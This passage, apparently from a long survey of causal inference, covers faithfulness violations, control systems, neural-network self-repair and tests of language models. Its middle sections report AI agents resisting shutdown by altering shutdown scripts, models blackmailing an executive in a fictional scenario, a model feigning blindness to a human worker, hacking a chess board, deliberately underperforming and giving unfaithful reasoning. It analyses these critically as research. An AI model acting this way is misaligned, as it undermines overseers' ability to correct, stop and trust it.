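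Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, rejects the assumption that nature picks coefficients at random. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, but we come across them all the time because we don't draw numbers at random from the number line. Similarly, biologists study organisms that have survived, and many organisms survive because opposing processes inside them balance.

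Her example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides. The slugs can seal off their outer tissue, and two separate ion pumps in their muscle cells work together to keep the balance of salts steady. As a result, the saltiness inside a slug is independent of the saltiness outside over a wide range, even though the outside saltiness affects the inside in several ways. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died before leaving many offspring, so selection would have made balanced coefficients common even if all the coefficients were equally likely at first.

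Andersen's argument succeeds against the defence, because measure zero implies a low probability only if we have some reason to spread the probability evenly. But it doesn't establish how common cancellation is, which depends on whether something has selected or adjusted the system to keep a particular quantity steady.

### Systems that hold a variable constant

A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature by adjusting the heating whenever the temperature drifts. Kennaway argues that control systems like this violate faithfulness without any fine tuning. His simplest model has two equations, which we can write for a heated room:

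rate of change of heating = k × (target − temperature) and temperature = heating + weather.

Here k determines how quickly the controller reacts. Kennaway simulated this system for 1,000 seconds with a fixed target, a fast controller and a slowly varying disturbance in place of the weather.

| | Correlation | Direct causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and temperature | 0.002 | Yes, in both directions |
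| Weather and temperature | 0.043 | Yes |
| Heating and weather | −0.999 | No |

Correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero in this simulation. The only strong correlation is therefore between two variables that affect each other only through the temperature, if at all, and neither correlates with the temperature. Longer records or a moderately different k would not change this. The better the thermostat works, the less the temperature varies with the weather.

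Kennaway also gives an example with a single causal path, so there is nothing to cancel. The current through a capacitor is proportional to V′, the rate of change of the voltage V across it. If a laboratory power supply varies V smoothly over a time T and returns it to its starting value, the average of V′ is (V_end − V_start)/T = 0, and the average of V × V′ is (V_end² − V_start²)/2T = 0. The covariance of voltage and current is therefore zero, even though the voltage completely determines the current. A plot of frequent measurements can still reveal the relation. But if the voltage varies irregularly and the experimenter measures it too rarely, the plot shows no pattern, and no other statistical measure of dependence will detect the relation either.

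Control systems also make experiments harder to interpret. If someone heats the room with a second stove, either the temperature doesn't change or the stove overpowers the thermostat, which then no longer works normally. A candle beside the thermostat seems to cool the rest of the room. Kennaway describes a test that uses this difficulty to detect controllers. If an experimenter changes something that ought to affect a variable and the variable hardly moves, she should suspect that a controller is compensating and look for whatever changed instead, which in the heated room would be the furnace's output.

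### How much harm the failures do

Weinberger agrees that these failures are widespread, but he thinks they do little harm to causal inference. He analyses the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and push down a sleeve, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. A brief change in workload affects the engine's speed at the next moment, which affects the arms, and so on in an unbroken chain. But once the engine has settled, its speed is independent of that brief change.

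On Weinberger's view, faithfulness fails here only if we apply a model of the short-run process to the long run. A model of the settled engine leaves out brief changes in workload and correctly predicts that a lasting change would alter the speed. The arrow between two variables can even point in opposite directions in the two models. In the short run the engine's speed determines the angle of the arms, but in the settled engine the angle is a cause of the speed. Weinberger concludes that turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat is not a cause of the room's long-run temperature, so the lack of a correlation between them is not misleading. He also suggests that we can find separate causes in a highly interconnected world only because so many disturbances die out in this way.

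Kennaway is much more pessimistic. He concludes that no method that relies on faithfulness applies to control systems, and that such systems are everywhere in biology and the social sciences. Andersen worries that a researcher who doesn't yet know the causal structure can't tell which time scale she is looking at. If a system recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds and her instrument takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, the disturbance will seem to have no effect. The right experiment could expose the effect, but she would need to know the structure to design it.

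They also differ over whether the data would reveal the failure. *Detection of unfaithfulness and robust causal inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) divides faithfulness into weaker conditions and shows that researchers can test some of them. Roughly, a failure is detectable if no causal graph fits all the independences in the data. Cancelling paths can escape detection because a false graph fits perfectly, as it did for the chatbot. Zhang and Spirtes count thermostats as detectable failures, but Kennaway maintains that data from his control systems always fit some graph, though never the correct one.

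Weinberger is right that a missing correlation can be the correct answer to one question. Someone who wants to know how warm the room will be this evening can ignore the oven, but they need to know that it gives off heat if they want to explain why the furnace has stopped running or predict what will happen when the thermostat breaks. Weinberger's solution also requires knowing the time scale on which the system settles, and Andersen argues that people often don't know it.

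### Effects that change direction

*When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophical preprint from 2026, describes how a correlation can also vanish in nonlinear systems in which the effect of one variable on another depends on the state of the whole system. In its example, the number of predators affects prey growth in one direction while the prey population is collapsing and in the opposite direction while it is recovering. If the system spends equal time in the two phases, the correlation over many years may be close to zero.

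The preprint contrasts this with cancelling paths, which need finely tuned coefficients. The contrast seems overstated, because equal time and an equally strong effect in each phase are also a kind of balance. If the effect is 0.6 in one phase and −0.6 in the other, and the first phase lasts 60% of the time, the average effect is 0.12, which about 550 observations would usually be enough to detect. The preprint concedes that exact cancellation is rare, but argues that a very weak correlation causes the same problem in practice. It also proves that in a large class of chaotic systems, the dependence between one variable now and another later shrinks towards zero as the delay grows. This doesn't show that the dependence is weak at short delays, so how often the problem arises remains an empirical question.

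If researchers knew the phases, they could solve the problem by separating them. When they don't, ecologists can use methods that reconstruct the system's behaviour from the order of the measurements. These methods do not depend on faithfulness, but they can fail when the data are noisy or too few, or when both variables follow the same seasonal cycle.

A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect when the effect depends on how that cause combines with another. Suppose that two switches control a hallway light, which is on when exactly one of them is up, and that people leave each switch up half the time. Knowing the position of one switch then doesn't help us predict whether the light is on unless we also know the position of the other. Ramazi and Kalantari (2026) point out in *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions* that standard discovery algorithms, including algorithms designed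 for weaker versions of faithfulness, can miss such relations.

### Self-repair in neural networks

Researchers often ablate a component of a language model, which means replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on unrelated text. The model's answers may stay the same even if the component matters, because later components sometimes make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

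Most language models process text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and neurons, which transform it. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of each possible next word. Researchers can therefore measure a component's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to a given word's score. Ablation measures its total effect, which also includes the effects of any changes it causes in later components.

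In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected the effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablation should also disrupt later layers. In most layers it was smaller, and the two measures agreed poorly. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Some later layers of neurons normally reduce the score of the likeliest word, and they reduced it less after the ablation.

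Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the running total before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

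The most closely studied case is a task for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the right name outscored the wrong one by 2.57, and still by 2.29 after they ablated all three heads. Eight backup heads compensated for much of the loss, as their direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also froze the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

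Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the main components are working. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, and their activations may not reveal which is which. Researchers can address this by ablating the main components first, then measuring how much each remaining component's importance increases. This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. In other tasks, its rankings agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires researchers to know the main components already.

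### Do the backups switch on?

Talk of dormant backups suggests that something in the network reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing does. They asked four models from different families whether simple statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal from these neurons in steps, written λ. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it favours neither verdict, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component to the correct verdict followed a straight line,

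E(λ) = a + γλ,

where γ is a constant for that component, and a is another constant that takes one value for true statements and a different one for false statements.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ = −0.5 and that a = 0.2 for true statements. In the intact model the component contributes −0.3, so it works against the correct verdict. With the signal removed it contributes 0.2. An experimenter who compared only these two states might think the component had started compensating for the loss, although it followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they examined, 52 were counterweights, 16 moved with the signal and 13 showed no reliable response. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well.

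A neural network with a counterweight has the same structure as the chatbot example. The signal supports the verdict directly, but it also drives a component that opposes the verdict. Ablating the signal removes both influences at once, so it correctly measures the signal's total effect, but it is a mistake to read that as the direct effect.

This explanation also fits some of what Gong and colleagues found. Their backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so they were not fully dormant, and their response grew as more name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on the same task and report that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all of them as counterweights. But their main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. A component that does switch on could still exist elsewhere, and the proof about dormant backups would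 apply to it.

### What a null result can rule out

If a researcher finds no correlation between users' claims and the chatbot's errors in 1,400 conversations, she can rule out, at the usual 5% level, a true correlation larger than about 0.05. The claims could still have a larger effect, because experts might ask easier questions, which would hide it. If she assigns the claims at random and still finds no correlation, she can also rule out a large average total effect in conversations like those she tested. Neither result rules out strong effects that cancel out, either because they act along different paths or because the claims reduce errors in some conversations and increase them in others.

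Similarly, an ablation that has no effect shows that the model can produce the same behaviour without that component, on the prompts tested and with the replacement activation used. It does not show that the component contributed nothing in the intact model. To find out, researchers can freeze the later components or ablate several components together, but they need some idea of which ones to test, because even GPT-2 Small, with only 144 attention heads, has more than 487,000 sets of three.

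A null result is stronger evidence against a causal hypothesis the less probable it would be if the hypothesis were true. On the assumptions used above for the chatbot, the two paths would leave a correlation smaller than 0.075 about 11% of the time. If I and D had no causal connection, the true correlation would always be that small, so establishing that it is that small would favour "no connection" by about nine to one. But if the system probably contains a controller or a backup, a null result is almost as likely with the causal relation as without it, and is hardly any evidence against the hypothesis.

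## What behavioural tests of AI systems show about causes

A researcher who finds a correlation still has to work out what explains it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot endorses a wrong answer in 40% of chats where the user claims to be an expert and in 20% of other chats. She has 1,000 chats of each kind and sorts them by how hard the question is.

| | Chats with a claim of expertise | Other chats |
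|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 750 | 250 |
| Errors on hard questions | 375 (50%) | 125 (50%) |
| Easy questions | 250 | 750 |
| Errors on easy questions | 25 (10%) | 75 (10%) |
| All errors | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |

On hard questions, the chatbot's error rate is the same with or without the claim of expertise, and the same is true on easy questions. The whole gap arises because people who claim expertise ask hard questions more often. The figures are also consistent with Cornfield's limits on a hidden common cause. Hard questions are three times as common among people who claim expertise, and five times as likely as easy ones to produce an error. Both numbers exceed the ratio of 2 between the two groups' error rates.

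Sorting worked here because the researcher thought of difficulty and could measure it. A counterfactual edit requires neither. She deletes the claim from the 1,000 prompts that contain it and reruns them, so each question stays as hard as it was. If difficulty explains the gap, the error rate will stay at about 40%. If the claim explains it, the rate will fall to about 20%. A fall to 30% would mean the claim accounts for half the gap. Chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than four or five points, so the likelihood ratio should strongly favour one explanation over the other.

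In a chat with several turns, deleting a claim may still leave some of its influence on the final answer, because the chatbot wrote its earlier replies after reading the claim. If the researcher leaves those replies in place, she will measure only the claim's direct effect. To measure the total effect, she has to let the chatbot write the earlier replies again.

An edit may also change more than she intended. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, check for this automatically. In one task, a language model diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a patient's description. The model rewrites the description to remove, for example, a mention of sensitivity to light, and then labels the features of the new text. The researchers keep the rewrite only if the intended feature changed and at most one or two others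 did. The check is useful, but the model judges its own rewrites, so a side effect it fails to label will go unnoticed. Even one other change could also be a confounder.

### Testing explanations on a large scale

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE ("Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits"), a system that automates the search for behaviour worth explaining as well as the edits. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first input, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, typically as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. The names "upper" and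 "lower" also triggered the error, whereas "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the replies to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour. This question stays fixed, so nobody can redefine the behaviour to suit a result. An investigating agent then runs 10 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new replies in each. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers keep investigations with an average score of at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about $2.

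For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations. Karvonen and colleagues turned these into 4,433 claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. They then removed claims with vague mechanisms, results that did not reappear in a second test, and edits that changed several things at once. After they also balanced the numbers of true and false claims, 1,294 claims remained.

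With 30 replies in each condition, chance would almost never produce a difference of 50 points. The lower threshold of 15 points is less reliable, because an edit that really reduces a behaviour from 50% to 25% would show a difference of 15 points or less about one time in five. Some of the "false" claims may therefore concern real but modest causes. Repeating the experiments should identify some of these.

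Karvonen and colleagues often find the resulting explanations compelling, but they expect many to be partly wrong or to omit important causes, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as their standard of truth. The error about randomNum illustrates why. Renaming the inputs nearly eliminates the error in this script, and the proposed explanation is that Gemma relies too heavily on the names and neglects the arithmetic. But Gemma might instead have been describing what the programmer apparently meant the function to do. Renaming the inputs would remove the error in that case too, because the new names give no clue to the programmer's intention. Asking explicitly what the code returns when run might distinguish the two explanations.

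Thinking of explanations may be easier than choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had found the cause of a behaviour with a tool that describes a model's activations. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that a good model can easily supply plausible rival explanations. However, researchers had already found the causes in all four cases, so the result doesn't show how often the true cause is one that nobody would guess.

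Tools that only read activations did not help to choose between explanations either. Three such tools failed to make a predictor more accurate at judging from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Their outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit targeted. But Karvonen and colleagues checked one tool's output for edits that had changed the behaviour, and found a statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims. The predictor was in much the same position as a researcher who has a correlation but no experiment.

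CHIVE includes only cases in which the behaviour is frequent, an edit changes it dramatically, and the mechanism is easy to state. Its results therefore do not show what share of a model's behaviour has a simple cause of this kind.

### Why models resisted shutdown

Edits are harder to interpret when the rival explanations concern what a model is trying to achieve. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that AI agents sometimes resisted being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the published experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions, for instance by altering the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's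 Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

We would expect the models to resist shutdown if they valued their own survival, but also if they were trying to finish the problems, as instructed, and had no reason to think that the shutdown mattered more. Schlatter and colleagues found that an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

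Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested the effect of ambiguity in the instructions more directly. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately used the command that would shut it down, a stricter standard than Palisade's.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
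|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority over all other instructions, with directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs of each. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted most when it faced erasure, but none did. If the models were trying to complete a task and could not tell which instruction took priority, their resistance should have disappeared once the instructions made this clear, or once the shutdown no longer interfered with the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore think ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than self-preservation does.

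Their clarified prompt both stated the priority of the shutdown and explained how to comply. They added the explanation because Gemini sometimes issued no command at all, apparently treating that as the right way to accept a shutdown. The strict standard also counted a run as non-compliant if Gemini looked around the file system first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the explanation and not from the stated priority.

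The results count heavily against a strong survival drive in this environment, but hardly at all against a weak one. A model with a weak preference for survival would still follow a clear instruction in each version of the test, so we would expect the same results. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this. Some critics add that a model which avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is already reasoning in the way that worries them, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. They think clear instructions override that reasoning only in the cases they explicitly cover.

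A Palisade researcher replied that the group had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the models resisted largely to complete the task. The two sides still disagree about how reliably instructions remove the behaviour. He pointed out that telling models to put shutdown first had not worked completely for every model, and that with enough searching one can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. Enough searching can also find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour, so it matters how many prompts a researcher tried. He said Palisade found the resistance on about its second attempt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's clarified prompts in their environment and found them less effective than their own, so the wording explains at least part of the disagreement.

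An independent one-week project published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, ran o4-mini 100 times in Palisade's environment. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs despite an instruction to allow it, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported resistance from an AI system controlling a robot, and said that explicit instructions reduced it but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

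Thorstad argues that these experiments give little support to fears that AI systems will resist shutdown when their actions threaten a catastrophe. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. These are fair reasons to limit the conclusion, but three models resisted in most runs before the experimenters added an instruction to comply, and developers cannot foresee every conflict between a task and a shutdown.

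A better test of self-preservation would hold the instructions fixed and change only whose survival is at stake. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test of this kind by Migliarini and colleagues. A model decides whether one piece of software should replace another, first in the role of the software in use and then in the role of its possible replacement. They infer a bias towards self-preservation if the model invents drawbacks of switching in the first role and dismisses the same drawbacks in the second. Task completion does not easily explain such a difference, but the model may simply be arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns to it.

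In a 2026 study from the University of California, models acted to protect other models from shutdown, but the cause is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports several possible explanations from the research, including imitation of protective behaviour in human writing and a general aversion to harming other agents. Researchers could help distinguish between these by replacing the threatened model with a person or an ordinary program and checking whether the behaviour persists.

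### Anecdotes and control conditions

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, see weak controls as a general problem in research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, impressed researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but they had no estimate of how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

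In a famous anecdote from OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The full prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much else the researcher suggested.

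Other studies report numbers but lack a comparison that would rule out a simpler explanation. In one, models answered dangerous questions incorrectly when researchers told them to. This shows that models can hide their abilities, but we would expect the same result if they were just following instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues nonetheless accept the study's claim about o3, because o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games.

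One proposed control for the shutdown experiments uses a choice that has no bearing on a model's survival. The model has instructions to recommend dessert A, then learns that dessert B is better. If it wavers between the desserts as models waver between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown finding may just be an example of how models handle conflicting instructions, rather than evidence of a survival drive.

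A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that controls are essential for measuring how inclined a model is to misbehave, since prompts can easily create an inclination. But he argued that controls matter less when the aim is to find failures. If a developer claims that its model always follows certain rules, one violation refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. Similarly, a single success may show that a model can do something difficult. Both points are correct, but explaining why the model broke the rule still requires a comparison.

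Some studies do compare different versions of a scenario. In an Anthropic experiment, models learned from fictional emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair, and many threatened to expose him. Summerfield and colleagues object that the story put strong pressure on the models and closed off other ways of reaching their goal. But in one version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and said that the replacement had the same priorities, and most models still resorted to blackmail. A conflict between goals therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario, but they could not separate these causes with this comparison.

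The two sides also disagree about whether to describe models as having beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. Their critic replies that users deal with the part a model usually plays, the helpful assistant, so that part's apparent desires matter. Describing the assistant as having desires is reasonable if it helps predict what the assistant will do in new situations. By the same standard, saying that a model "wants" to survive adds nothing if we can already predict everything it does from its instructions.

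### What a model's stated reasons add

Many of these studies quote a reasoning model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, as evidence of its motives. This text may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that whenever Gemini was told in advance to allow a shutdown and did not comply, its reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. They treated this as a clue and tested it by changing the instructions.

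Their caution was justified, because a chain of thought can omit what changed the answer. Chen and colleagues tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Summerfield and colleagues describe the experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hint often made a model switch to the suggested answer, but models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20–30% of cases.

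Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody knows how often to expect such omissions by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model switches to the hinted answer on 25% of questions with the hint, and would have switched to it on 5% anyway because its answers vary. The hint then causes only four in five of the switches, and honest reasoning would leave it out of the remaining fifth. Random variation of this size could not explain why the reasoning leaves out the hint 70–80% of the time. But it could explain most of the 20–30% omission rate that Summerfield and colleagues give elsewhere in the same paper, so only the higher rate is strong evidence that the reasoning was incomplete.

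A model's mention of a hint is therefore more informative than its silence. Suppose a model's chain of thought mentions the hint in 25% of cases where the hint changed the answer and in 2% of cases where it did not. A mention is then about twelve times as likely if the hint changed the answer, while silence is only 1.3 times as likely if it did not. Finding no sign of a motive in a chain of thought is therefore very weak evidence that the motive was absent.

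Tests with hints are also artificial, because the researchers know what they planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes how inconsistent behaviour can reveal the same problem without planted hints. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and support it with different reasoning each time. Models that reason at length did better in this study, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier work suggests that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that reasons faithfully on one kind of question may not do so on another.

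### Training models to explain themselves

Developers may be able to train models to give more accurate reasons for their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments to train two models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models were the small Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model that had run the investigations of its own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. They also got better at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training had not targeted hints.

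On the new cases, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside observer that saw the same transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has special access to its own workings by training Qwen3-8B and a Llama model to predict each other's behaviour. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The trained models' reports therefore seem to be informed predictions that an outside observer could also make, so they should not count as an independent source of evidence.

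Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, got a more encouraging result with a different test. They trained a model to say how its answer would change without a certain cue, and took the correct explanations from its behaviour before the training. The training also changed the model's behaviour somewhat, so the correct explanation was sometimes different for its old and new behaviour. In these cases, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements about people's moral conflicts and 63% for refusals. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to its original behaviour.

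A model that had only memorised its training examples would have kept describing its old behaviour. Guo and colleagues also ruled out that the new behaviour was simply easier for any observer to predict, and a test of the model's internals suggested that the answers and the explanations share some computation. Their findings do not strictly contradict the other study, because tracking a change in one's own behaviour is a different task from outperforming an outsider with the same training data. Earlier studies of whether models have special access to themselves also had conflicting results.

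Good results with hints may not extend to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved explanations by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint, but by only 2 points on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write open-ended explanations. These helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Anyone who can rerun the model can check such a claim by making the edit. Self-explanations would be most valuable when this check is impossible, but convincing mistakes would also be hardest to detect then.

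## What interventions inside a model show about causes

Editing a prompt can show that a user's claim to be an expert changes the chatbot's answer, but not what happens inside the model between the prompt and the answer. To study that, researchers can intervene on the model's activations. Several rival explanations can still fit the results of such an intervention.

### Probes, patching and steering

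Suppose researchers want to know whether the chatbot's activations contain information about the user's claim. They run the chatbot on many chats, half of them with the claim, and record its activations at one layer at the end of each prompt. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the chat contains the claim if the total is above a threshold. They test the probe on chats not used for training.

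If the probe is right 95% of the time, the activations correlate strongly with the claim. This correlation is expected because the prompt contains the words of the claim, and it does not show that the chatbot uses the information when it answers. The probe may not even be detecting the claim. If experts ask harder questions, it may have learned to detect hard questions instead.

Activation patching is an intervention. Researchers take one question with and without the claim, and measure how strongly the chatbot favours the right answer by subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's. Suppose the result is 4.0 without the claim (the "clean" run) and −1.0 with it (the "corrupted" run), so the claim makes the chatbot prefer the wrong answer. The researchers then repeat the corrupted run, but partway through they replace one component's activations with those from the clean run.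 If the result is now 2.5, the patch has recovered

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.7

of the difference between the two runs.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims" and treats a score near 1 as a sign that the component is sufficient to carry the information. The experiment establishes that changing these activations changed the output. But a score of 0.7 does not mean the component is responsible for 70% of the effect, because the scores of different components need not add up to 1. Suppose the right answer depends on two components, and researchers patch one at a time.

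| | Clean activation copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted activation copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | Full recovery | No change |
| Both components are necessary | No recovery | The right answer disappears |

A researcher who patches activations in only one direction could miss both components in one of these two cases. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) therefore endorses an earlier recommendation to patch in both directions.

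Steering is another kind of intervention. Researchers might take the average activations in chats with the claim, subtract the average in chats without it, and add the resulting list of numbers, multiplied by some strength, to the activations in a new chat. If errors become more frequent as the strength increases, the researchers have found a way to control the behaviour. But the list may also reflect other differences between the two sets of chats. If people who claim expertise also sound more confident, steering may work only because it makes the user seem confident. Joshi and colleagues also cite cases where a probe was accurate but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

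### Pearl's three levels

Joshi and colleagues classify these findings by Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence that answers a question at one level does not by itself answer questions at a higher level. Their example is refusal. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak, can still get a model to comply.

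| Level | Question | What a positive finding supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | Researchers can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism of refusal, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
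| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change in the activations would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

Here h stands for the activations and y for refusal. The first row concerns whether P(y | h) differs from P(y) when the activations are only observed. The second concerns whether P(y | do(h = h′)) differs from P(y), where an intervention sets the activations to h′.

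Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims about language models are mostly impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A researcher can rerun the model on the same prompt with the same random choices, change some activations and see whether the model refuses. Verification is harder when the claim is about a concept, for example that the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous. To test this, researchers need to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising the danger and nothing more.

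To check whether researchers respect these levels, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared what each method can establish with what the wording suggests. For example, they took "correlates with" as a claim about association, "mediates" as a claim about intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual claims. The wording was stronger than the evidence in 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5%). In 76 cases the gap was one level, typically because a paper described the result of patching as "the circuit" for a behaviour. In the other 23 it was two levels, typically because a paper said that a successful probe showed what the model "encodes".

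These figures are rough. Language models did most of the classification, and their agreement about the gaps was only moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Joshi and colleagues also scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can detect something. When they reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from such conventions, the share fell to 47%. They stress that such a gap does not make a finding wrong. Still, a reader who takes "the model encodes honesty here" literally may expect an intervention to work when nobody has tried one.

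### Several circuits can pass the same test

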